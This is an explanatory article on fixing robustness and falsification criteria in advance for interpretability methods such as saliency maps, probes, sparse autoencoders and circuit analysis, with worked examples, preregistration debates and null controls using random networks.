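# Pre-specified robustness criteria for accepting or rejecting interpretability methods

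## Interpretability methods and the case for fixing tests in advance

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Anyone with access to the network can record them, but a person can learn little from reading several thousand numbers. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns an account of what the network computes or represents. Researchers use this account to support a claim about the network, for example that an X-ray classifier relies on lung tissue rather than on a hospital's label in the corner of the film.

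Many of these accounts change or disappear when the input, the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) or the analyst's settings change. A pre-specified robustness criterion addresses this problem by setting out, before anyone has seen the results, which test a method or claim has to pass and what each outcome will mean.

### The methods and what people claim from them

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score based on the network's output for that input, and is usually displayed as a heatmap. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a map that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat. The usual claim is that the ears led the network to answer "cat".

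A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations from one layer to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Researchers take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents that property. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in its survey of failures that a probe can detect information the network encodes but does not use.

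A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to rebuild a vector of a language model's activations from a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers treat that list as a dictionary of the concepts the model has learned (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*).

Circuit analysis identifies a small subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out one of its behaviours. The analyst finds these components by ablation, which removes a component's activation, or by patching, which replaces it with an activation saved from a different input. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) calls patching fundamental to the field. If patching in the activations of a few components from a corrupted prompt changes the model's answer from the right one to the corrupted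 one, those components belong to the circuit. The size of the circuit depends on how much of the model's prediction the analyst requires it to explain, which *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) sets at 90%.

Researchers use these methods to answer different questions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) associates probing with testing whether a network encodes a property, patching with testing whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis with identifying the algorithm that leads from input to output. Problems often arise when someone treats evidence that a network encodes a property as evidence of which algorithm it uses.

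### What a test can reject

Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, made an early call for falsifiable interpretability research, meaning research whose claims could be proved wrong. They argued that researchers relied too heavily on intuition. A vivid picture makes researchers feel they understand a network whether or not the picture matches it, and those who inspect pictures by eye can unintentionally select the ones that fit their expectations. Intuition is also a poor guide to systems with thousands of dimensions. For example, they note that most of a bell curve's mass lies near the centre in one dimension, but in many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell some distance away.

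The cases they collect show that a test can reject different things, sometimes only a single finding. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that one neuron in a network trained to predict text tracked whether the text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this "sentiment neuron" in 2019, the network's ability to label sentiment hardly changed. This result counted against the further claim that the network depends on the neuron, but the neuron may still track sentiment, and nothing followed about other neurons.

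A broader claim was that class-selective neurons, which respond much more to some categories of input than to others, matter for how networks function. Ablation experiments gave mixed results, partly because several neurons can carry the same information and partly because removing a neuron from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn it in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Reducing selectivity left performance largely intact and in some cases improved it.

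In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, and found that many of the methods still returned nearly the same map. When a method fails in this way, every claim that rests on its maps loses that support, even if the claim is true. It matters whether a test targets the finding, the general claim or the method, because a researcher who has not specified this in advance can later blame a failure on whichever they least mind giving up.

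Leavitt and Morcos also show how to make a claim falsifiable. The claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because nobody can say what the opposite would look like. A prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because some will turn up by chance. Their strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Under the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on features spread across combinations of neurons, removing the combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. This is a large improvement, but an analyst must still decide how close to proportional is close enough.

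### Robustness, faithfulness and usefulness

Robustness is the degree to which a method's output stays the same under changes that should not matter to the claim. Faithfulness is the degree to which the method's explanation matches what the network computes. The literature confuses the two. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity. Their own definition of robustness covers changes to the input but not to seeds or settings.

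Two formulas for saliency maps make the difference plain. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, write f for the network, x for the input and Φ(f, x) for the map. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map over all inputs y within a small distance r of x:

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖

Infidelity compares the map with the network's behaviour. Subtract some amount I from the input, use the map's scores to predict how far the output will fall, and take the squared gap between prediction and fact, averaged over many choices of I:

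average of [ I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Lower values are better on both measures. But Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, which returns the same map whatever the input, has the lowest possible sensitivity. For example, if a toy network's output is three times the first of its two inputs, a method that always returns the map (0, 1) has a sensitivity of zero but wrongly gives all the credit to the second input. Lowering the first input by one lowers the output by three, while the map implies no change, so the squared error is nine. The correct map for this network, (3, 0), is also constant, so a test of sensitivity alone could not distinguish the two.

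Robustness is still worth testing. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages the maps of nearby inputs, usually improved both sensitivity and fidelity. An unstable map is therefore a reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't prove one, because the network's own output may change sharply around that input.

Measures of faithfulness disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes this to "faithful" being an incompletely specified relation, so that each measure commits to one reading of what the explanation claims. A criterion that only requires an explanation to be faithful therefore leaves the test largely unspecified.

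Usefulness is a separate criterion. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by whether its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. A faithful account can fail this test if it is too long for anyone to use. In a related 2017 experiment that Leavitt and Morcos cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images.

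### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to be a form of model evaluation, alongside benchmark scores, and argue that this is possible only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances. It is predictive if it specifies what the network will do in conditions nobody has yet tried.

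In Lee and colleagues' main example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", and an analyst finds a neuron that controls the choice. Suppose that in the data at hand all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or to men, which would suggest no bias. Both interpretations reproduce perfectly on that data. Only a sentence about a doctor who is not a man, or a man who is not a doctor, can decide between them, so Lee and colleagues treat falsifiability and reproducibility as necessary but insufficient without prediction.

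They grade four families of methods against these standards: SAEs, probes, concept bottleneck models (which base their predictions on concepts that experts have labelled), and attention (the weights a language model gives to different words in its input).

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
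| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family passes all three. The grades are judgements about whole families rather than measurements, and five of the twelve grades are "maybe". That seems about right, because whether a probing result is falsifiable depends on what its user claims from it and has agreed to count as failure.

### The dead salmon

A standard example of an analysis that detects an effect where none exists comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Craig Bennett and his colleagues reported that a scan of a dead Atlantic salmon appeared to show brain activity. They had wanted an object with varied tissue to test their scanner and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, had already tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was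 feeling.

Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal between task and rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, tested 8,064 voxels. They used a conventional threshold that a voxel with no real response has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing, and ignored groups smaller than three voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. With that many tests, noise alone should produce about eight hits at this threshold. When the team applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at relaxed settings.

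The salmon scan is persuasive because everyone knew beforehand that a dead fish has no brain activity to detect. In a living volunteer, the same cluster might have passed for a discovery. The scan served as a null control, which applies the same analysis to a system known to lack what the analyst is looking for. The case also shows that fixing a threshold in advance does not make it a good one. The one-in-a-thousand threshold was a convention long before the scan, but it was too lenient for thousands of tests.

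Corrections were already available in every major software package, but researchers used them unevenly. In their 2010 journal paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* used corrections, but only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session did. They add that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. By the time the study won an Ig Nobel prize in 2012, the team estimated that 10% of studies were uncorrected, down from 25–40%, though it is unclear how much the salmon study contributed to that drop.

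*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the example to neural networks, where saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It uses the example to argue that explanations should be treated as statistical estimates.

### Why the criterion has to come first

An analyst who corrects only the comparisons that will survive correction is choosing the rule after seeing the results. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much this kind of freedom raises the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 samples of random data containing no effect and counted how often an analyst would find one at the 5% level. Freedom to choose between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding the freedom to collect more data after a nonsignificant test,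 to adjust for gender, and to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 60.7%. Using the same practices with real students, they also obtained a statistically significant but impossible effect, in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

All of this can happen without dishonesty, because each choice is defensible on its own and people who want a result are good at finding reasons for the choice that produces it. An interpretability analyst has at least as much freedom in choosing the metric, the ablation method, the prompts to include and the examples to print. If a circuit recovers 82% of a behaviour, a threshold of 80% will seem natural to someone who has already seen that number.

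*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, sets its numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a claim that misses its threshold fails in a specific way and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form. The benefit is easiest to see when the result is unwelcome. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) set out to support a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma, a Google language model, and found the reverse. The hypotheses, analysis and decision rule were written down before anyone inspected the measurements, so readers have little reason to suspect that someone steered the analysis towards a surprising result. Fixing the test in advance does not, however, show that the study measured the right quantity.

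Confirmatory work tests a plan fixed in advance. Exploratory work looks for patterns without such a plan, and may produce hypotheses for a later study to test. Preregistration separates the two with a dated, unalterable record of the hypotheses, criteria and analysis plan, made before the results are in. It does not rank one above the other. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* stresses that many important discoveries came from exploration, and that the purpose is to show which analysis is which. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, so that readers learn if someone tried fifteen prompts before settling on the registered one.

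Research on methods rarely distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory work. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 115 biostatistics papers that evaluated statistical methods in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*. None of the papers called any part of its research exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses. In 92% of them, the evaluation included a method that the same paper proposed. Lange and colleagues consider nearly all such evaluations exploratory, because researchers prefer their own method and have often tuned it on the data they then use to evaluate it. The survey did not cover interpretability, but papers that introduce and evaluate a new interpretability method are open to the same objection.

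*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. An analyst who reports every analysis attempted, and corrects for their number, can indeed reach a sound conclusion without preregistering, but readers cannot tell whether the list of analyses is complete. A dated plan gives them something to compare the paper against, provided the plan is specific enough for them to notice departures from it.

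## What a pre-specified criterion contains and how it is locked

A plan is specific enough if two people who apply it to the same measurements must reach the same verdict. A hypothesis and a significance level are not enough to ensure this. A complete criterion has eight parts, and if one is missing, the analyst has to make a choice after seeing the results.

### The eight parts

The criterion starts with the exact claim to be tested. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) uses three preregistered studies of small networks that process simulated fluid flow to show that "the network has learned physics" is too loose to test. This could mean that a probe can read a physical quantity from the activations, that the quantity dominates the main directions in which the activations vary, or that pushing the activations along some direction changes the quantity in the output. One of these can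 be true while another is false. In exploratory work, Modgil found a direction that tracked the shape of a flow's energy spectrum almost perfectly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), yet pushing along it barely changed the output. The claim should also identify the system. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks for the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without renaming it.

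A pre-specified criterion also states what quantity will be measured. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies language models that spoil an otherwise correct calculation by writing one wrong plus or minus sign. It measures the model's score for the sign it wrote minus its score for the other sign, at the position just before the sign appears. Anyone with the model could compute this without asking for clarification.

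The criterion then lists the changes that the result must survive, such as new inputs, new random seeds or different analysis settings. One of Modgil's changes was to shift the input by a few pixels. Training seemed to improve a probe's score for reading the number of vortices by 0.221, where the threshold for a gain to count was 0.20. When Modgil averaged over 64 small shifts of the input, the gain fell to 0.176. A rule written beforehand attributed any gain that fell below the threshold in this way to tolerance of shifts, so this gain no longer counted as evidence of physical structure.

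The statistic's uncertainty estimate needs to cover the variation relevant to the claim. Modgil predicted that adding a certain training penalty would lower one score by at least 0.20 in each of two kinds of network. The prediction held for one kind. For the other, the score fell by 0.262 in the networks from the exploratory stage but by only 0.149 in newly trained networks (95% interval 0.105 to 0.193), so the prediction failed. The earlier figure lies well outside that interval because the interval comes from resampling the simulated flows, which leaves out differences between training runs.

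A threshold is a number plus a rule for how the interval must relate to it. In the case above, the estimate had to reach 0.20 and the interval only had to exclude zero. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a study of whether circuit analyses of one model agree, also used 0.20, for a different measure, but required the interval's lower end to exceed it. An estimate of 0.25 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.45 would pass the first rule and fail the second.

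The plan must also state how to read each outcome, because meeting a criterion can be a bad result. In the criteria table of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), "yes" can mean that an unfavourable condition holds. One criterion is met if a matching method improves on a simpler one by less than 0.19. The improvement was 0.35, so the entry is "no", although a larger improvement is better for the method.

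If a plan allows only two verdicts, even a study too small to decide anything must receive one of them. Modgil's third study therefore included a middle verdict. The design would be supported if it produced two working controls, one for a flow's overall strength and one for its spectral shape, in at least four of five newly trained networks. Success in three would count as partial support, and in two or fewer as failure. The design succeeded in three. With so few networks, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%, so "partially supported" doesn't establish whether the design usually works.

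Researchers apply the rules for invalid runs before judging whether the claim passed. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) fixes this order because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look like an absence of effect. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, labels a prediction "unscoreable" when the measurement fails a validity check, and never counts it as a pass or a fail.

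Mahale fixed two exclusion rules before looking at any circuit. One removed 52% of the 15,840 specifications (complete sets of analysis choices). The share removed ranged from 0.3% under one evaluation metric to 78% under another. Fixing the rule in advance stopped Mahale from choosing exclusions to suit the result, but it did not keep the remaining sample balanced across metrics.

The last part is the fallback claim, which states what the researcher may still say if the test fails. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) pairs every outcome, including failure, with a claim written in advance. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. Without a fallback, a researcher writes the weaker claim while looking at the data and will naturally pick the strongest version the data allow.

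### A criterion for a truth probe

Suppose a researcher has a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. It is 95% accurate on the topics in its training data, and the researcher wants to claim that it works across topics. The criterion might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe distinguishes true from false statements across topics, including topics absent from its training data |
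| Quantity | Share of statements the probe labels correctly |
| Change to survive | Two new topics with 400 statements each, half of them true; same model, layer and probe |
| Statistic | Accuracy on each topic, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Threshold | 0.80 |
| Reading for one topic | Pass if the lower bound is at least 0.80; fail if the upper bound is below 0.80; otherwise inconclusive |
| Reading for the general claim | Accept if both topics pass; reject if either fails; otherwise inconclusive |
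| Invalid runs and exclusions | Replace duplicate or disputed statements before running the probe; repeat a run only after a software error |
| Fallback | The probe works on its training topics and on any new topic that passed |

With 400 statements, the interval extends about four percentage points on either side of the estimate. A topic therefore passes at roughly 84% correct or higher, fails at roughly 76% or lower, and is inconclusive in between. One failure is enough to reject the claim, because the claim is that the probe works across topics. Two passes would be only modest support, since there are many more topics.

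### Locking the plan

A criterion constrains its author only if nobody can change it unnoticed. Most of these studies save the plan as a commit, a snapshot in a version-control system such as git. Many also publish a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file.

A hash shows that two copies of a plan match, but it cannot show when they were written. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges this limit. One of its plans was frozen at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026, but only a private repository records the time, so readers have to take the date on trust. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) instead directs researchers to public sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which add their own time stamps.

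A third-party time stamp must also predate the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework and notes that the time stamp precedes the preprint, but this by itself does not show that the plan came before the results.

Dating a criterion also doesn't help much if the researcher has already explored the data. Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers and thresholds on 1,000 cases, froze them, and scored their predictions once on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and the researchers reported the six that failed. A claim about networks in general can be tested on new networks. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* tested its predictions about small recurrent networks on 300 new models. At the operating point fixed in advance, 97.8% of its positive predictions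 were correct, but 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their thresholds.

Software can enforce the rule that the test data is opened only once. In Modgil's second and third studies, the program that loaded the test data ran only if the frozen evaluation script had called it and the plan was committed and unmodified. Modgil also committed a hash of every trained network due for scoring, which ruled out swapping in a better one later.

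The wording of the conclusion also needs to be locked, because a researcher can follow the numerical criteria and still overstate the result. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each direction the result might take. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* fixed the sentences allowed under each outcome. Modgil's middle verdict also had fixed text, stating that the design does not work reliably in all training runs and would need improvement before use.

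Researchers may still need to depart from the plan, so the lock needs a dated log of deviations. Mahale's log is an append-only file, so entries can be added but not removed. Each entry records whether Mahale made the decision before or after seeing the affected result. This is the most useful information in the log, because a change made without knowledge of the result could not have been an attempt to improve it. When some of the planned confidence intervals turned out to be unusable, Mahale reported those quantities without intervals, because picking a new method in response to a result was the habit the study criticised.

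### A preregistered prediction that reversed

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, by the independent researcher Larry Richards, illustrates how these parts work together. Richards asked whether the geometry inside Gemma 2 2B is more curved along directions that carry meaning.

Holonomy is a way to measure curvature. If you carry an arrow around a closed loop on a flat sheet without turning it, it comes back pointing the same way. On a globe, an arrow that travels from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole returns turned by 90 degrees. Richards traced small loops through the activations at layer 12 and measured how far a set of reference directions turned, using the geometry that the step from layer 12 to layer 13 gives to the space. The score is the angle turned, θ, divided by the area enclosed, A:

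H = |θ| / A

Dividing by the area prevents larger loops from scoring higher simply because they are larger.

Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. Active-feature planes used two SAE features that were active on the passage of text, mixed-feature planes used one active and one inactive feature, and random planes used two random directions. The main prediction was that active-feature planes would have more holonomy than mixed-feature planes. Richards measured each kind of plane at two magnitudes for 390 passages, which gave 2,340 measurements. Magnitude is how far the activation extends into the plane. Richards had to match it across planes because active-feature planes tended to have larger magnitudes, which alone might have explained a difference in holonomy.

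An effect counted as material only if it changed holonomy by a factor of at least 1.25, or 0.2231 on the analysis's log scale. Richards chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large. A prediction was corroborated if its whole 95% interval lay above the threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below it, and inconclusive if the interval contained it. If the data could not support the comparison, the verdict was "undefined".

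| Prediction | Estimate (log scale) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-feature planes have more holonomy than mixed-feature planes | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 | Falsified |
| Larger magnitude raises holonomy | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 | Falsified |
| Holonomy rises from random to mixed-feature to active-feature planes | None | None | Undefined |

Active-feature planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed-feature planes. The interval runs from a 14% reduction to a 36% reduction, so the direction of the reversal is clear but its size is less certain. Richards describes the reversal as material, but the same rule applied to a predicted decrease would have returned "inconclusive", because the threshold with its sign reversed is −0.2231 and the interval extends up to −0.149.

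The second prediction shows a weakness in the labels. Its interval includes zero, so magnitude may have had no effect, yet it received the same verdict as a clear reversal. A separate verdict for effects in the opposite direction would have distinguished the two cases.

Richards could not decide the third prediction because random planes had much lower magnitudes than active-feature and mixed-feature planes, which left no common range for comparing all three. Following the plan's fallback for this case, Richards compared only the active-feature and mixed-feature planes and left the three-way order undefined.

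Before the experiment, Richards had to revise the study's first design because the variance used to plan the sample size came from the wrong point in the network. Richards re-estimated the variance on reserved pilot data and froze the design again. Later, a planned check on whether the loops sat in unusual regions of activation space could not be run, because 390 activations are too few to estimate the required covariance in 2,304 dimensions. Simple arithmetic could have shown this before the freeze, but the plan did include a cruder substitute.

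The locked plan does not explain the reversal. Active-feature planes used the strongest usable pair of active features, so the effect could come from strength of activation rather than meaning. Mixed-feature planes were also half active. After the verdict, Richards found that differences in how far the loops distorted the reference directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. Part of the result may therefore reflect stretching and shearing instead of rotation. Richards reported this check as an addition to the locked plan and did not change the verdict.

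### Does a locked plan reveal how severe a test was?

In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) disputes a common argument for preregistration, that it helps readers judge the severity of a test.

One concerns what severity means. For the philosopher Karl Popper, it depends on how much more probable a hypothesis h makes the evidence e than background knowledge b does alone:

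severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

Preregistration does not change the likelihood ratio. If a result has a probability of 90% under the hypothesis and 10% under background knowledge, the ratio is nine, whether the researcher wrote down the hypothesis before or after the experiment.

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, by contrast, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Unreported tests matter here because they raise the chance of a false positive. A researcher who runs three tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, chance of at least one. Rubin accepts that a precise plan helps readers detect unreported tests, but only if the researcher treats the plan as fixed. Someone willing to change it whenever the data seem to require it might have run any number of other tests on other samples, so nobody can calculate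 the error rate. Across surveys of five fields, Rubin finds that about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once.

Rubin reports a reply from the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who thinks peers can still assess a deviation by considering which other analyses were defensible and what results they give. Rubin answers that this ignores the further changes researchers would have made with other samples.

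Interpretability researchers can answer much of this objection by writing the branches into the plan, as the Gemma study did for its missing comparison, so that readers know every route the analysis could have taken. They can also rehearse the whole analysis on spare data, as Modgil did before the first study's test run, and find many of the surprises before freezing the plan. The objection still applies to unplanned changes made after seeing a result. Rubin is right that Popper's measure needs no dates, but a reader who wants to know how easily a false claim about a network could have passed is asking Mayo's question.

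### Do fixed plans hamper discovery?

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between a sceptic and a defender of preregistration. The sceptic observes that many projects begin with a wish to understand a model and have no explicit hypothesis. For example, a 2019 study of a multilingual model found that knowledge transferred best between languages of similar structure, but the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which similarities would matter. The defender replies that exploratory work need not be registered, and that a confirmatory study can become exploratory if the researchers openly relabel it.

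The sceptic also argues that if registration brings prestige, supervisors will steer students towards confirmatory work. The defender welcomes this, which does little to answer the objection. Requiring fixed plans only for confirmatory claims leaves researchers free to explore, but it cannot make reviewers value exploration.

Pre-specification is difficult partly because researchers try to fix too much in advance. Participants who tried the two-step procedure in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) struggled to turn a broad problem into a concrete specification. The study suggests that researchers may sometimes do better to specify a process, such as how they will select variables, than to name the variables.

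A single project can also alternate between exploration and confirmation. Modgil labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, and found the rule for identifying the spectral-shape control through exploration. Modgil then froze that rule and tested it on five new networks, where it fell one short of the target. A failed test can also lead to new exploration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results, including the hypothesis in its title, to clear failures against its fixed thresholds.

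## Tests against random models and random features

A basic test of any interpretability method is to compare its explanation of the trained network with its explanation of a network that has learned nothing. This is a null control, like the salmon scan. If the two explanations look equally good, the first is no evidence about what the trained network learned, because the analyst would have obtained a similar one without any learning. The result depends largely on what the analyst randomizes and how they measure the quality of the explanations.

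### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known tests of this kind. Its model-randomization test starts with a trained image classifier and its saliency map for one image. The analyst replaces the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and redraws the map, then repeats this for each layer below until every layer is random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, the largest network tested. In another version, the analyst randomizes each layer separately, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers the map depends on.

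The label-randomization test checks whether a saliency map depends on the relationship between images and labels. The analyst shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 0 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorizing, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The analyst then compares maps from this network and a properly trained one on the same test images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain the link between scans and diagnoses.

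| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly | Pass |
| GradCAM | Activations in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Pass |
| Guided BackProp | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Fail |
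| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the real one | Mixed |

Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network.

The mixed results depend on how one compares the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomized, and measures that ignored the sign of each pixel's score also found the maps similar. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. A linear model shows why the outline can stay visible. If the output is w·x, the gradient is w, so random weights give a map of pure noise, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives a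 noisy copy of the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as having fully passed.

Others have since disputed the verdict on Integrated Gradients. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a 2018 reply showed the method passes if the comparison uses signed scores. A plan for this test therefore has to state whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

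### Ranking the real result among random ones

One random network gives only a rough comparison, since another might have done better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the idea into a statistical test. The analyst chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces, and computes it for the trained network. They then create B random networks, run the same method on each from the beginning, and count how many do at least as well:

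p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If it were no different from the random ones, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks this is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. A single random network that does as well raises p to 0.095, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass.

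Twenty random networks are too few for an analyst who runs many tests at once. If the analyst tests 12 layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for multiple testing, at least 239 random networks are needed before any layer can pass.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probes, using 100 random networks for each. One probe uses the layers of BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it at any layer from probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers scramble the words but keep them distinguishable, so the probe itself can learn which words appear in negative reviews. A probe for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

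The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model, Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the model's original embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each word before any further computation. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore clearly contribute, but most of the location information was already in the embeddings. Someone comparing the trained model with random guessing would have attributed that information to the layers.

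### Choosing what to randomize

The Pythia test would have meant something different if the copies had also had random embeddings. *The Dead Salmons* lists several possible nulls and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each rules out a different explanation of a good score.

| Null | What it leaves intact | What a better real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels for the probe | The trained network | The probe could have fitted any labels this well |
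| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | The finding has nothing to do with particular neurons |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input data | Architecture and data alone produce the score |
| Random layers with the original embeddings | What the embeddings have learned | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One reinitialized block of layers | Everything learned outside the block | The block's training made no difference |
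| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | The finding was there before the later training |

Shuffled labels are the weakest null here, because any information in the words themselves is enough to beat them. Adebayo and colleagues ran a different test, which takes more compute, by shuffling the labels used to train the network. A partly trained checkpoint can be a much stronger null. If a researcher claims that a circuit does arithmetic, finding an equally good circuit in a checkpoint that cannot yet add casts doubt on the claim, even though both networks have learned a great deal. Another common null for circuits is a random circuit of the same size.

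A null also has to suit the method. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so it scores the same on rotated activations as on the originals and the comparison is worthless, though the same null is a sensible test of a claim about single neurons. Compute is rarely a good excuse for leaving nulls out, because rotating activations or reinitializing one block requires no retraining and at most one extra run of the network.

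### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

SAEs need no labels, so researchers often judge them by whether another language model can explain their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the underlying model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions:

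- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the original embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

For 100 features of each SAE, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those words activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

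In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

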